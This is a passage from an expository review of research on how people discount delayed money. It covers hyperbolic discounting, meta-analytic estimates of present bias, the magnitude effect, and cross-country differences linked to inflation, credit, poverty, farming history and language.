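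This too can make people look like hyperbolic discounters. Suppose someone is choosing between $500 now and $550 in a year. The payments are one year apart and their average delay is six months, so the gap is 200 per cent of the average delay. If both payments are moved back a year, the gap is still one year but only 67 per cent of the average delay. The extra wait looks shorter by comparison and the extra $50 looks the same, so the person becomes more willing to wait.

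Ericson and colleagues fitted such models and several discounting models to part of a large set of online choices, then used them to predict the rest. The comparison model predicted better than either exponential or hyperbolic discounting. This is a fair test because fitting noise doesn't help a model with more parameters predict new choices. But the researchers fitted one set of weights to everyone. In a 2018 commentary, Wulff and van den Bos objected that the ranking of models depends on modelling decisions like this one. A single discount rate fits poorly when people discount at very different rates, even if each of them discounts in a perfectly regular way.

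The most radical explanation is that people find the questions hard. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) gave people problems with the same arithmetic as a delayed payment but no delay. The amount shrinks by a fixed percentage a given number of times, and what remains is paid immediately. If $100 shrinks by 4 per cent 12 times, it is worth about $61, and after 60 times it is worth about $9. These problems have right answers that don't depend on how patient someone is.

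People made errors that looked like hyperbolic discounting. They reduced the payment too little as the number of steps grew. For example, someone might value the $100 at $50 after 12 steps, which implies shrinkage of 5.6 per cent a step, but at $30 after 60 steps, which implies only 2 per cent. People who made larger errors of this kind also showed stronger anomalies when the delays were real. The anomalies were also more common among people who gave inconsistent answers or said they were unsure what the delayed payment was worth to them.

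People may give similar answers about delayed payments and payments that shrink in steps for different reasons, so the similarity does not show that all apparent impatience is miscalculation. For example, people who misunderstand the instructions may treat a shrinking payment as if it were a delayed one. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues raised that objection to Oprea's similar experiments with lotteries, in which many participants had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Pooled estimates also suggest that people show more present bias about food or tedious work than about money, and the difficulty of the calculation alone does not obviously explain this difference.

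This possibility complicates comparisons between countries. One population could look more hyperbolic than another because its members had less practice with percentages, or because the translation was harder to follow. Wang and colleagues' students had to name a sum of money for ten years ahead, which is among the most difficult questions of this kind.

Across the populations studied, people want a lower yearly return for a long wait from today than for a short one. Hyperbolic, quasi-hyperbolic and subadditive discounters all produce this pattern, and so do people who compare percentages or guess. The evidence counts strongly against exponential discounting as a description of these answers, in rich and poor countries alike. It does not establish that the ordinary hyperbola, or any other single function, describes people everywhere. To narrow the possibilities, researchers would have to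 run studies in many countries that ask each participant about the same interval starting at several different times from today, and repeat some of the questions to measure error.

### Pooled estimates of present bias

Even if everyone had the same kind of curve, its parameters could differ. The largest collections of parameter values are meta-analyses, which combine estimates from many experiments.

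*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) collects 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. All came from experiments in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date, instead of choosing one or the other. For example, a person might keep any part of $20 today and receive $1.10 next month for each dollar given up. By varying the dates and the return, researchers can use the same answers to estimate β, δ and how value grows with the size of a payment.

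About 77 per cent of the estimates of β were below 1, which indicates present bias. In the 2019 version of the article, Imai and colleagues put the average β for money at 0.994 when they weighted each estimate by its precision, and at 0.976 when they used a model that allows the true value to vary between studies. For unpleasant tasks, the corresponding averages were 0.907 and 0.880.

These averages may exaggerate present bias, because researchers who expect to find it may be slower to publish when they don't. Small, imprecise experiments would then appear in print mainly when chance had pushed β well below 1. One correction is to measure how the estimates change with precision and extend the trend to a hypothetical study with no error. For money, this gave a β of 1.000, and two other corrections gave 0.987 and 0.991. For tasks, the first method gave 0.993 and the others gave 0.904 and 0.927.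 Imai and colleagues settled on 0.90 to 0.93 for tasks, although their first method leaves almost no present bias for either tasks or money.

*Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) included experiments of every type and found a much lower β for money, 0.82, or 0.87 after correcting for selective reporting. Their newer analysis, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2025), covers 86 studies and gives a corrected β of 0.938 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For rewards other than money, it is 0.750.

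A person with a β of 0.82 wants $122 instead of $100 to accept any delay, before any added compensation for its length. With a β of 0.938, that person wants $107. The best estimate of this premium has fallen by about two-thirds within a few years, from $22 to $7, as the researchers added studies and changed how they handled selective reporting. A comparison that treats 0.82 as the human value would now use the wrong target.

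The pooled β also depends on who took part in the experiments and how they were paid. Imai and colleagues found more present bias when people received the "immediate" money by the end of the session than when they received it later the same day. Cheung and colleagues found more present bias in adults than in university students, in Europe than in North America, and when payment came by bank transfer rather than in cash. They found no significant difference in present bias between real and hypothetical choices.

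Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual discount rates*, pooled estimates of the discount rate. After correcting for a tendency not to publish unintuitive results, they put the average at 33 per cent a year, which makes $500 now worth about as much as $665 in a year. This average combines results that differ systematically between laboratory and field experiments and between students and broader samples. People were also less patient about health than about money.

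An average rate is also hard to apply if rates fall with delay. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.5 per year has an annual rate of 50 per cent over one year but about 20 per cent over ten. The mean of many studies then depends on which delays the researchers chose.

None of these averages represents the world. Of the 36 budget studies that Imai and colleagues found with reported parameter values, 13 came from North America, nine from Asia, eight from Europe, five from Africa and only one from South America, where people were least patient in several surveys. Three-quarters of the papers in Cheung and colleagues' 2021 analysis came from developed countries, and only one, Wang and colleagues' 53-country survey, compared countries. More recent experiments fill a little of this gap. Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias among Chinese high-school students from low-income families,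 who took 7 per cent more money on the earlier date when they decided that day than when they decided in advance.

### Whether countries share the same parameters

The study of students in St Louis is one direct comparison of how steeply groups discount at many delays. Du and colleagues did not compare the groups' k values, because the meaning of k depends on the power s. In the earlier examples, one person had k = 1.035 per year and s = 0.571, and another had k = 0.5 per year and s = 1. Both want $150 after a year, although the first person's k is about twice as large.

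Instead, the researchers plotted each student's values against the delay, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. An area of 1 means the student doesn't discount, and an area close to 0 means delayed money is worth almost nothing to them. The average was 0.41 for the Japanese students, 0.30 for the Americans and 0.29 for the Chinese. With so few students, the evidence of a difference is modest (p ≈ 0.04), but it agrees with the surveys in which Japan scores as patient.

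The area mostly reflects very long delays. The last ten years make up half of the graph's width, and the first year only a twentieth. Two groups could therefore have equal areas and still give quite different answers to a question about next month.

The 53-country survey compares far more populations with far fewer questions. Across those countries, β and δ have a correlation of 0.59, according to Rieger and colleagues, so where students seem more present-biased they also tend to discount later years more heavily. It is tempting to treat these as two national traits that happen to go together. But if every country had an ordinary hyperbola and only k varied, the survey's formulas would produce the same relation:

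| k per year | Sums wanted in 1 and 10 years | β | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $110 and $200 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | $150 and $600 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 2 | $300 and $2,100 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

If populations differed only in how steeply they discount, they would still appear to differ in both parameters. The correlation between the two parameters is well below 1, so populations may differ in more than steepness, though errors in the students' answers would also weaken the correlation.

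It is also unclear whether another survey would reproduce each country's values. Rieger and colleagues compared the values with those from a separate study that also used one-year and ten-year questions. The correlations were close to zero (−0.11 for β and −0.07 for δ), but the two studies shared only seven countries. With so few, the true correlation for β could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7.

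The case for shared parameters is much weaker than the case for a shared pattern. People in different countries want different amounts for the same wait. Japanese and American samples can both have discount rates that fall as the delay grows, but a sum that satisfies one may be too small for the other. The estimated β for money has also varied, even when researchers pooled dozens of studies. The sums that a stated population asked for at a stated delay are therefore a better human comparison than a β or k taken from a fitted curve.

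## Whether discounting depends on the size of the sum

Comparing two discount rates requires knowing the size of the sums as well as the delay. A person who shows the magnitude effect might take $500 now over $550 in a year, but wait a year for $5,500 rather than take $5,000 now. Their k is above 0.10 per year in the first choice and below 0.10 in the second, so no single k fits both. Exponential and quasi-hyperbolic curves cannot fit both choices either. They too multiply the delayed sum by a fraction that depends only on the delay, so they predict the same preference when both payments are ten times larger.

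One solution is to let k fall as the delayed sum grows. Vincent (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian estimation and hypothesis testing for delay discounting tasks*, uses this formula:

k = exp(m × ln A + c)

Here A is the delayed sum, c sets the general level of discounting, and m sets how quickly k changes with the sum. From 19 earlier studies of hypothetical dollars, Vincent estimated an average m of −0.243 and an average c of −4.716, with k per day. For two sums, that gives:

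$100: k = exp(−0.243 × 4.605 − 4.716) ≈ 0.0029 per day, or 1.07 per year

$10,000: k = exp(−0.243 × 9.210 − 4.716) ≈ 0.00095 per day, or 0.35 per year

On the hyperbolic curve, $100 in a year is worth about $48 now, while $10,000 in a year is worth about $7,416. k falls by two-thirds when the sum is a hundred times larger, by 43 per cent when it is ten times larger, and by about 16 per cent when it doubles.

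The 19 studies differ much less in how steeply k falls as the sum grows (the slope) than in the overall level of k (set by c). A study one standard deviation above average in c has a k about three times the average at every sum, so its k for $10,000 would be about the same as an average study's k for $100.

### Hypothetical sums from $100 to $100,000

The classic estimates come from *Rate of temporal discounting decreases with amount of reward* (Green, Myerson and McFadden, 1997). Twenty students chose between money now and $100, $2,000, $25,000 or $100,000 later, at seven delays from three months to 20 years. All the money was hypothetical. The students discounted larger sums less steeply, but the effect levelled off at about $25,000. The table gives some of the results as yearly rates.

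| Delay | $100 | $2,000 | $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 21% | 12% |
| 1 year | 39% | 12% | 9% |
| 5 years | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 20 years | 8% | 7% | 6% |

The effect of the sum's size seems to fade at long delays, partly because even a small difference in yearly rates compounds into a large difference in value. At 8 per cent a year, a dollar in 20 years is worth 21 cents now, and at 6 per cent it is worth 31 cents. The students therefore still valued each dollar of the larger sum nearly 50 per cent more than each dollar of the smaller one.

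People may discount small sums steeply because they want a minimum payment for waiting. A person who wants 9 per cent a year plus a flat $22 would value $100 due in a year at about $72 today, which implies an annual rate of 39 per cent. For $2,000 the same rule gives about 10 per cent, and for $25,000 about 9 per cent. These figures are close to the students' one-year answers.

Rounding has a similar effect on very small sums. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2011), in a draft of *Discounting Behavior and the Magnitude Effect*, calculate that someone with a yearly rate of 10 per cent would want $10.04 in two weeks instead of $10 today. If that person rounds up to $11, the implied rate is 249 per cent. In one experiment they review, 95.6 per cent of 1,620 answers were in whole dollars. But rounding to the dollar can't explain much of the students' 39 per cent, because a dollar is only one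 per cent of $100.

The size of the effect also depends on how people compare the two sums. *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task* reports experiments in which wording that drew attention to the relative difference between the sums weakened the effect, for losses as well as gains. This would make sense if people normally notice that a $500 difference is much larger than a $50 difference, even when each is 10 per cent of the smaller payment in its pair.

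### A paid study of Danish adults

*Discounting Behavior and the Magnitude Effect* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2013) tested for the effect with real money and a sample meant to represent Danish adults. According to their draft, 89 people chose between 1,500 kroner (roughly $300) today and a larger sum later, and 109 did the same with 3,000 kroner (roughly $600). The delays ran from two weeks to a year. Each person made 40 such choices and had a 10 per cent chance of receiving the money from one of them, by bank transfer if they had chosen to wait.

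The average discount rate was 11.3 per cent a year for the smaller sum and 7.9 per cent for the larger. The medians were almost equal, and Andersen and colleagues prefer them because a few very impatient people pull up the averages. The researchers conclude that the effect of the sum's size is statistically significant but too small to matter economically over a year.

They contrast it with an earlier paid experiment in which students discounted $10 by 5.6 per cent a day and $20 by 3.6 per cent. Compounded over a year, the first rate exceeds 43 billion per cent and is more than a thousand times the second. But the longest delay in that experiment was 29 days, and the daily rates differ by a factor of only about 1.6, compared with 1.4 for the Danish averages.

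The Danish study also only doubled the sum. Vincent's average formula predicts that doubling the sum lowers k by about 16 per cent, while the Danish average fell by 30 per cent. The averages therefore fit the older literature better than the researchers suggest, although the medians do not. The study is good evidence that discounting need not change much between $300 and $600, but it provides little information about how discounting differs between $100 and $10,000.

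In Andersen and colleagues' draft, the effect of the sum's size disappeared when they added choices in which the earlier payment was also delayed, by a month. That fits the idea that people want a fixed extra amount for having to wait, whatever the sum. If both payments involve the inconvenience of a later bank transfer, that inconvenience is no longer a reason to prefer either one.

### When extra money is worth less

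The Danish rates are low partly because Andersen and colleagues, like Meissner and colleagues, corrected for the diminishing value of extra money. They measured it by giving the same people 40 choices between lotteries. One choice was between an even chance of 2,000 or 1,600 kroner and an even chance of 3,850 or 100. The second option pays 175 kroner more on average, so someone who prefers the first apparently gets relatively little from the kroner above 2,000. They modeled the value of a sum M as M^(1−r)/(1−r), where a higher r means that value levels off faster. They estimated r and the discount rate together, so that uncertainty about one carried over to the other.

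The average r was 0.57. Suppose a person with this r values 3,000 kroner now and 3,300 kroner in a year equally. To that person, 3,300 kroner is only (3,300/3,000)^0.43, or about 1.04, times as valuable as 3,000, so the discount rate is 4 per cent instead of 10. In the draft, this correction lowered the average estimated rate from 28.1 to 15.9 per cent for the smaller sum and from 24.4 to 9.9 per cent for the larger.

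Diminishing value of this kind makes people look more impatient, but it cannot produce the magnitude effect, because the formula depends only on the ratio between the two sums, and 330 to 300 is the same ratio as 3,300 to 3,000. The researchers also added 130 kroner of ordinary daily spending to each payment, which means people would want a slightly higher percentage for larger sums, the opposite of the magnitude effect. With r at 0.57 and a true rate of 10 per cent, a person would want 17.5 per cent more to wait a year for 1,500 kroner, and 19 per cent more for 3,000.

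The correction assumes that people's attitudes to risk show how much they value extra money, which is doubtful. *On Four Types of Devaluation of Outcomes Due to Their Costs*, a review, reports that people discount large sums less steeply than small ones when the money is delayed, but more steeply when it is uncertain. One curve for the value of money can't easily explain both. In *Intertemporal Choice Experiments and Large-Stakes Behavior*, Aycinena, Blazsek and colleagues (2019) used choices about when to receive money to estimate how much the value of extra money diminishes, and found that it diminishes far less than researchers typically infer from lotteries. A corrected discount rate therefore depends on whether the correction comes from choices about risk or choices about timing.

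### A tenth of a month's income and a whole month's

In all 61 countries that Ruggeri and colleagues surveyed, the average score was lower for gains of about a month's income than for gains of a tenth of that, although a person with a single discount rate, k, should score the same on both. In a pilot with 360 people in the United States, Australia and Canada, most people chose the earlier payment when the sums were smaller, but choices were closer to evenly split when the sums were larger. Everyone answered the questions about the smaller sums first, so practice or boredom could explain some of the difference.

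Only 13.8 per cent of people, or 20 per cent according to the supplement, met the criterion for the magnitude effect, which was to refuse a 10 per cent return for waiting on the smaller sum but accept it on the larger. Someone who needs a 60 per cent return to wait for the smaller sum and 25 per cent for the larger is much more patient with the larger sum, but isn't counted as showing the effect because they would refuse 10 per cent on both.

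Suppose everyone follows Vincent's average slope, wanting a return 43 per cent lower when the sums are ten times larger. Only people who want between 10 and 17.5 per cent on the smaller sum will change their answer when offered a 10 per cent return. If the returns people want on the smaller sum are spread evenly from 0 to 50 per cent, 15 per cent of the population will meet the criterion, even though everyone shows the effect. On the survey's scale from 0 to 5, the average score would fall from 3.3 to 2.8.

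The criterion also makes countries hard to compare. Most Lebanese respondents refused even 50 per cent on the smaller sum, so they would have had to become much more patient to accept 10 per cent on the larger. Few of them would probably meet the criterion, even if the effect is common in Lebanon. A better test would compare each person's scores on the two sets and count how many people's scores fell and how many rose.

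### Money to pay

Gain-loss asymmetry was the most common anomaly in 49 of the 61 countries. But people could show it just by choosing "now" every time, so Ruggeri and colleagues' result needs support from studies that measured discount rates for losses.

Such studies exist, though mostly with American students and hypothetical money. In one by the psychologist Gretchen Chapman, which Andersen and colleagues review, 77 students wrote down the later sum that would match an immediate gain or loss. Over one year, their rates were roughly:

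| Sum | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 130% | 60% |
| $1,500 | 55% | 25% |
| $4,500 | 55% | 25% |

The students discounted losses at less than half the rate they discounted gains, and discounted small losses more steeply than large ones. Over nine years, the size of the sum made no clear difference.

People may pay early because they dislike having a bill hanging over them. *Why wait?* (2026) models this by adding dread for as long as the loss is still to come. Suppose a person discounts everything at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and a year of dread is as bad as losing 2.5 per cent of the bill. A gain of $550 in a year is worth about $498 now, so the person takes $500 now instead. A bill of $550 due in a year is as bad as losing about $511 now, with $498 for the bill and $13 for the dread, both discounted, so the person pays $500 now instead. Someone can therefore show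 gain-loss asymmetry, taking money early and paying bills early, while discounting gains and losses at the same rate.

### Large real sums in poorer countries

A few experiments have offered poor households sums that were large for them. *Bounded awareness and anomalies in intertemporal choice* (Holden and Quiggin, 2017) used paid price lists with a random sample of rural households in Malawi. The largest sums were 20 times the basic amount, and some exceeded 10,000 kwacha (about $35), when a day's wage was about 300 kwacha. The delays ran from one month to a year.

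The magnitude effect, in which people discount larger sums less, was very strong even after the researchers used lottery choices to correct for the diminishing value of extra money. When they assumed that people weighed each payment against a background amount equal to a day's wage, the estimated discount rates for large sums and long delays were negative. Raising the background amount to 5,000 kwacha made the rates positive, but the effect remained.

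Holden and Quiggin propose that people "zoom out" when more money is at stake and consider more of their finances. In their model, the discount rate stays constant, but the background amount, the money people consider alongside the offer, grows with the sum on offer and with the delay. The model accounts for the pattern, but nobody observed the background amounts, and the researchers chose how they grow by trying several formulas on the data. In *Intertemporal choice bracketing and the measurement of time preferences*, Alem, Loeser and Mahajan combined repeated choices about money with a large cash transfer. They found that participants took their finances into account when judging the offers, which is a reason to doubt that zooming in is automatic.

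Aycinena and colleagues studied 490 people, nearly all women, in a Guatemalan cash-transfer programme for poor families. Each had a one-in-thirty chance of winning 1,200 quetzales, more than the median household's monthly income. They chose in advance whether to receive it all on one date or spread it out, for example as two payments of 600 three months apart. 78 per cent chose to spread the money out, even though doing so earned no interest.

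Someone who discounts at all and values every quetzal equally would take the whole sum at once. From smaller allocations of 100 quetzales, the researchers estimated that these participants discounted the future by about 23 per cent a year, but that a second large payment on the same day was worth much less to them than the first. Someone worried about spending the money too soon would also choose to spread it out. The smaller allocations also helped to predict who would spread the large sum. The working paper describes those choices as "closely predicted", while the published version, *Intertemporal choice experiments and large-stakes behavior* (Aycinena, Blazsek and colleagues, 2022), more cautiously describes them as "significantly correlated".

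These results show that poor people don't always take large sums early. But they don't give an international estimate of the magnitude effect, because the Malawian and Guatemalan participants faced different kinds of choice.

### Three ways to make sums comparable

If discounting depends on the size of the sum, researchers comparing countries have to decide which sums count as equal. They can convert at market exchange rates, so that the sums are worth the same in dollars, or at purchasing power parity, so that they buy the same quantity of local goods. They can also set each sum as the same share of income, so that it has the same weight in an average household's budget.

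The American equivalent of 1,200 quetzales varies widely with the method of conversion. The first two rows use the 2013 conversion rates that Aycinena and colleagues report, and the third uses the monthly income on which the American questions in the 61-country survey were based. The last column applies Vincent's average formula to each American sum.

| Held equal | American counterpart | Expected k per year |
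|---|---|---|
| Nominal value | $153 | 0.96 |
| Purchasing power | $296 | 0.82 |
| Share of income | About $5,000 | 0.41 |

The method of converting sums between countries could by itself more than double the American k in a comparison with Guatemala. Kosfeld and colleagues matched purchasing power, while Falk and colleagues and Ruggeri and colleagues matched income. Matching income is the natural choice for studying how people treat a sum that matters equally to their household, but it equalises the sums only for typical households. A tenth of an average month's income is half a month's pay for someone who earns a fifth of the average.

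No method of converting sums between currencies makes the numbers themselves equal. Falk and colleagues, for example, matched 323,000 dong to €202. If people respond to the absolute difference between two numbers as well as the percentage difference, even perfectly converted sums could present people in different countries with different choices.

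## Income, inflation and culture as explanations of country differences

Even when the sums are matched across countries, an offer to wait a year can differ in real value because inflation differs. In the 61-country survey by Ruggeri and colleagues, people who kept choosing the immediate payment were eventually offered 50 per cent more, in local currency, to wait a year. If prices also rise by 50 per cent over that year, $750 at the end of it buys what $500 buys today. Someone who takes the $500 gives up no real return, so the choice is not evidence of impatience. High measured discounting in a country might reflect a preference for having things sooner, or a sensible response to prices, credit and a shortage of cash.

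### How inflation changes a survey score

The real return on waiting is the growth in money divided by the growth in prices:

real return = (1 + money return) / (1 + inflation) − 1

At 50 per cent inflation, the survey's first offer, $550 for $500, has a real return of −27 per cent.

Suppose a person will wait a year for 5 per cent more purchasing power, wherever they live. The table shows how that person would score, from 0 (most patient) to 5, on the survey's questions about small gains.

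| Expected inflation | Value of $750 in a year, at today's prices | Sum the person wants instead of $500 now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $735 | $536 | 2 |
| 10% | $682 | $578 | 3 |
| 20% | $625 | $630 | 4 |
| 50% | $500 | $788 | 5 |
| 100% | $375 | $1,050 | 5 |

Although the person is equally patient in every row, the scores cover the full range of national averages, from 2.6 to 4.8, and extend beyond it.

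Inflation also makes it sensible to postpone bills, because the later payment is worth less. Someone who doesn't discount at all but expects prices to rise by 51 per cent a year should take every gain now and put off every payment, and would therefore get the maximum impatience score of 19.

### Argentina and Lebanon

Argentina had the highest average score, 14.1. The survey ran there, as elsewhere, between late July and early September 2021. Argentine prices rose by 50.9 per cent during 2021, according to the national statistics institute, INDEC (2022). The broadcaster El Doce reported that the annual rate had fallen for three months in a row by December, so it must have been higher in September.

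Respondents deciding whether to wait had to think about the following year's inflation. LatinNews reported that analysts in a central bank poll published in January 2022 predicted a rate of 54.8 per cent for that year. At that rate, a respondent would lose about 3 per cent in purchasing power by waiting for the survey's best offer and 29 per cent by waiting for the first offer.

Argentina's score is therefore poor evidence that Argentines are unusually impatient. Yet Argentines did not decide by purchasing power alone. If they had, they would have postponed nearly every payment, but they scored 3.6 out of 5 on the questions about postponing payments.

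Lebanon fits the calculation worse. Its currency was collapsing, and its respondents took almost every gain immediately, but they also tended to pay at once. Ruggeri and colleagues report the same pattern across countries with severe hyperinflation, where discounting was extreme for gains but not for payments. Inflation can account for the answers about gains but not those about payments. People may pay at once because they fear they won't have the money later or because they dislike owing it.

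### Inflation across many countries

Before collecting data, Ruggeri and colleagues predicted that inflation would matter mainly above 10 per cent a year, and especially above 50 per cent. They found that inflation was modestly related to discounting scores, and that the relation became much stronger at high rates and then levelled off. Some levelling is inevitable, because people who already refuse every offer cannot score any higher.

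They also found fewer anomalies where inflation was higher, except for gain-loss asymmetry, which was slightly more common. Always choosing "now" produces the same pattern, so this result does not necessarily mean that inflation makes people more consistent.

Other surveys give a weaker result. Wang, Rieger and Hens found no association between students' discounting and either current inflation or its recent peak. *Patience decreases with age for the poor but not for the rich* by Burro, McDonald and colleagues (2021) covers more than 50,000 people in 65 countries, who each chose between an extra month's income today and two extra months' income in a year. In an earlier version of the analysis (2020), the correlation between a country's inflation in 2014 and the share of its participants who chose to wait was −0.27.

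The surveys may disagree less than they seem to. If only very high inflation has much effect, a simple correlation depends heavily on the few countries that have it. The question about months of income is also ambiguous. Someone who takes "twice your normal monthly income" to mean income a year from now may expect wages to have risen with prices, in which case inflation would hardly affect their answer.

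### Argentines and Britons facing the same inflation

Macchia, Plagnol and Reimers (2018), in *Does experience with high inflation affect intertemporal decision making?*, varied the inflation rate in an experiment with 219 Argentines and 174 Britons. In 2016, inflation was about 40 per cent in Argentina and 1.6 per cent in Britain. Participants imagined inheriting an investment in an unnamed country. Some were told that inflation there was 2 per cent a year, and others that it was 20 per cent. They then chose between smaller sums now and 10,000 units of an invented currency after delays of one month to five years.

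The researchers measured discounting by the area under each person's discount curve, where 1 means no discounting. At 20 per cent inflation, the area was 0.110 larger for British participants than for Argentine ones, so Argentines discounted more steeply even when both groups had the same information about prices.

Among Argentines, the area was 0.065 larger at 2 per cent inflation than at 20 per cent (p = 0.04), and among Britons it was 0.030 larger. Macchia and colleagues describe the first figure as the average effect for all participants, but given the reference groups in their regression, it applies only to Argentines. They found no significant difference between the two countries' responses and concluded that living with high inflation had not made Argentines more sensitive to it. The evidence for that is weak, because the 95 per cent interval runs from an Argentine response 0.06 smaller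 than the British one to one 0.13 larger. The effect of the stated inflation rate was also no longer significant when the researchers added back 99 people who had failed to recall details of the scenario.

Participants reacted too little to inflation. Money buys more than twice as much after five years of 2 per cent inflation as after five years of 20 per cent, but participants valued the five-year payment only about 1.5 times as much at the lower rate. Britons discounted about as steeply as inflation alone would justify at 20 per cent, which would leave no impatience, but far more steeply than it could justify at 2 per cent. They do not seem to have added an allowance for rising prices to a fixed preference.

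The remaining gap between the countries could be cultural, but Argentines may also have expected the stated inflation rate to climb. The scenario described the investment as safe because the government backed it, which may not reassure people who have lived through a government default. Participants also differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

A comparison within one country avoids some of these problems. Macchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Ostaszewski, Green and Myerson (1998) in which Polish participants discounted sums in old zlotys, a currency with a history of high inflation, more steeply than sums in dollars. A general Polish preference for getting things sooner cannot explain this difference, because it would apply to both currencies.

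### Borrowing rates

Even with stable prices, people who can borrow or save should compare a delayed payment with the interest rates available to them. Suppose someone owes $500 on a credit card at 21.19 per cent, the average American rate that Dykstra gives for 2023. If they take $500 now and clear the debt, they avoid owing about $606 in a year. They should therefore refuse $550 or $600 in a year but accept $750, so they would score 4 on small gains however patient they are.

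Cheap credit has the opposite effect. Someone who can borrow at 8 per cent can choose the $550 in a year, borrow $509 against it today and have more to spend now than if they had taken the $500, so even a very impatient person should choose the later payment. Few people make such calculations when they answer a survey, but habits formed by expensive or cheap credit could push their answers in the same directions.

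In the 2020 analysis by Burro and colleagues, patience has a correlation of −0.44 with real interest rates across 44 countries. This could be because expensive credit leads people to take money early, or because an impatient population saves little and wants to borrow, which would push interest rates up.

### Shortage of cash before payday

People who cannot borrow may need money today because they have run out. Comparing poor people with rich people is a bad way to test this, since the two groups differ in many other ways. In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) instead recruited 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less and randomly assigned them to receive a survey shortly before or shortly after payday.

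The first of the study's two samples made the choices about time. In that sample, the before-payday group had 22 per cent less cash at the median and 31 per cent less in the bank than the after-payday group. About 1,000 of the participants divided $500 between an earlier and a later payment, with interest on whatever they left for later. The earlier payment came either that day or in four weeks, and about 1 per cent of participants were paid according to one of their choices.

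Carvalho and colleagues found that before payday, people put $5.30 more into the earlier payment when it came that day than when it came in four weeks, while after payday they put $5.30 less into it. This $10.60 difference looks like present bias caused by a lack of money. The study found no such difference in how people responded to interest or to the length of the delay.

The same people also chose between a shorter survey soon and a longer one a month later. If running short of money had made people more impatient in general, the before-payday group should have been more eager to put off work too. Both groups showed similar present bias about the work. The researchers therefore think the most likely explanation is that people short of cash needed money more that day. The effect on money choices was also significant only among people without a credit card, though it did not differ significantly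 from the effect among cardholders.

The study is good evidence that circumstances can change choices about money without changing a person's general attitude to time, but weaker evidence about differences between countries. The effect was only about 2 per cent of the $500, partly because some of the before-payday group answered after they had been paid. The shortage was also brief and expected. Years of poverty could have a much larger effect, or a different one.

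### Age, poverty and patience

Burro and colleagues looked at lasting differences in income. Within countries, they found little difference in patience between rich and poor young adults, but a gap appeared at older ages. In the 2020 analysis, the share of people who chose to wait was 2.7 percentage points lower for each extra ten years of age in the poorest fifth, 1.4 points lower in the middle fifth and, according to the regression coefficients, about 0.2 points lower in the richest fifth.

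One explanation is that poverty gradually makes people less patient, because urgent needs keep taking priority over plans. Another is that patience determines who becomes poor. A young person's income has had little time to reflect their own saving and education, but by 60 the impatient may have moved into the poorest fifth and the patient into the richest. Both explanations would produce the same gap, and a survey that questioned each person only once can't distinguish them. Following the same people for decades would help.

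Poor people may also expect to live for fewer years. Sunde, Falk and Hermle (2026), in *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience*, used life tables to estimate the remaining life expectancy of 80,000 people in 76 countries. People with a longer remaining life expectancy were more patient than others of the same age. Discounting a later reward is reasonable if a person may not live to enjoy it, although most adults are unlikely to die within a year. Life expectancy is also correlated with wealth, health care and stable government, any of which might affect patience.

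### Crop yields and long-term orientation

In cultural explanations, populations may have learned different attitudes to waiting long ago and passed them on. Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, trace the differences to farming. A farmer gives up food and labour at planting for a harvest months later. Where land and climate gave a large harvest in return, patient farmers did better and could pass on their attitudes to more surviving children or to neighbours who copied them.

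Actual harvests depend partly on how patient farmers are, so the researchers instead estimated how many calories each area's soil and climate could produce. They also used the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1500, which raised potential yields more in some places than in others for reasons unrelated to local attitudes. Countries whose people descend from populations in areas with higher potential yields now score higher on long-term orientation.

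Fertile places differ in many other ways, and good land might simply have made them richer, so Galor and Özak also compare children of migrants who live in the same country but whose parents came from different ones. Those with ancestors from high-yield places also tend to be more oriented to the long term. Local prices, banks and wages cannot easily explain this difference, though families may bring wealth and education with them as well as attitudes.

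A more serious problem for explaining temporal discounting is that Galor and Özak's country comparison uses Geert Hofstede's long-term orientation as its outcome. That measure correlates only moderately with patience in the Global Preference Survey. In the 2020 analysis by Burro and colleagues, its correlation with choosing two months' income later over one month's income now was −0.01 across 53 countries. Galor and Özak also link crop yields to saving and smoking, so they may well have found a lasting influence on how people plan. But their findings are not evidence that crop yields explain why respondents in one country want more money to wait a year than respondents in another.

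### The grammar of the future tense

*The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior* (Chen, 2013) proposed a different cultural cause, language. English speakers usually mark the future, as in "it will rain tomorrow", while German speakers can say the equivalent of "it rains tomorrow". Chen argued that speaking of the future in the same way as the present makes it feel closer, and so makes people more willing to save.

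Chen compared households in the same country with similar incomes, education and family structure to separate language from national conditions. Households whose language does not require speakers to mark the future grammatically were about 30 per cent more likely to have saved in a given year. Inflation and interest rates cannot explain this difference, because both groups faced the same ones.

But people inherit much else along with their language. Dutch, German and the Scandinavian languages descend from a common ancestor, and their speakers also share religious and political history. If one ancestral population happened both to value saving and to lack an obligatory future tense, its descendants would produce many matching cases that all had a single origin, a difficulty known as Galton's problem.

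In *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* (2015), Roberts, Winters and Chen himself retested the association between future-tense grammar and saving, correcting for the languages' shared ancestry and geographical closeness. The association generally became weaker, and it was not significant under the strictest tests using data on individuals, though it survived several other tests. Roberts and colleagues recommended experiments and case studies instead of further large correlational studies. That seems right, since the remaining association is too sensitive to the method of correction to show that grammar causes saving.

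### Patience and national income

Patience may affect a country's conditions as well as result from them. Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues (2022) studied this possibility in *Patience and Comparative Development*, using the Global Preference Survey. According to a summary from their research institute, ECONtribute's *World Savings Day on October 30*, patience statistically accounts for about 40 per cent of the differences in income per head, much the same figure as in Falk and colleagues. More patient countries also have more physical capital and education, and patience is related to income among regions and individuals within countries too.

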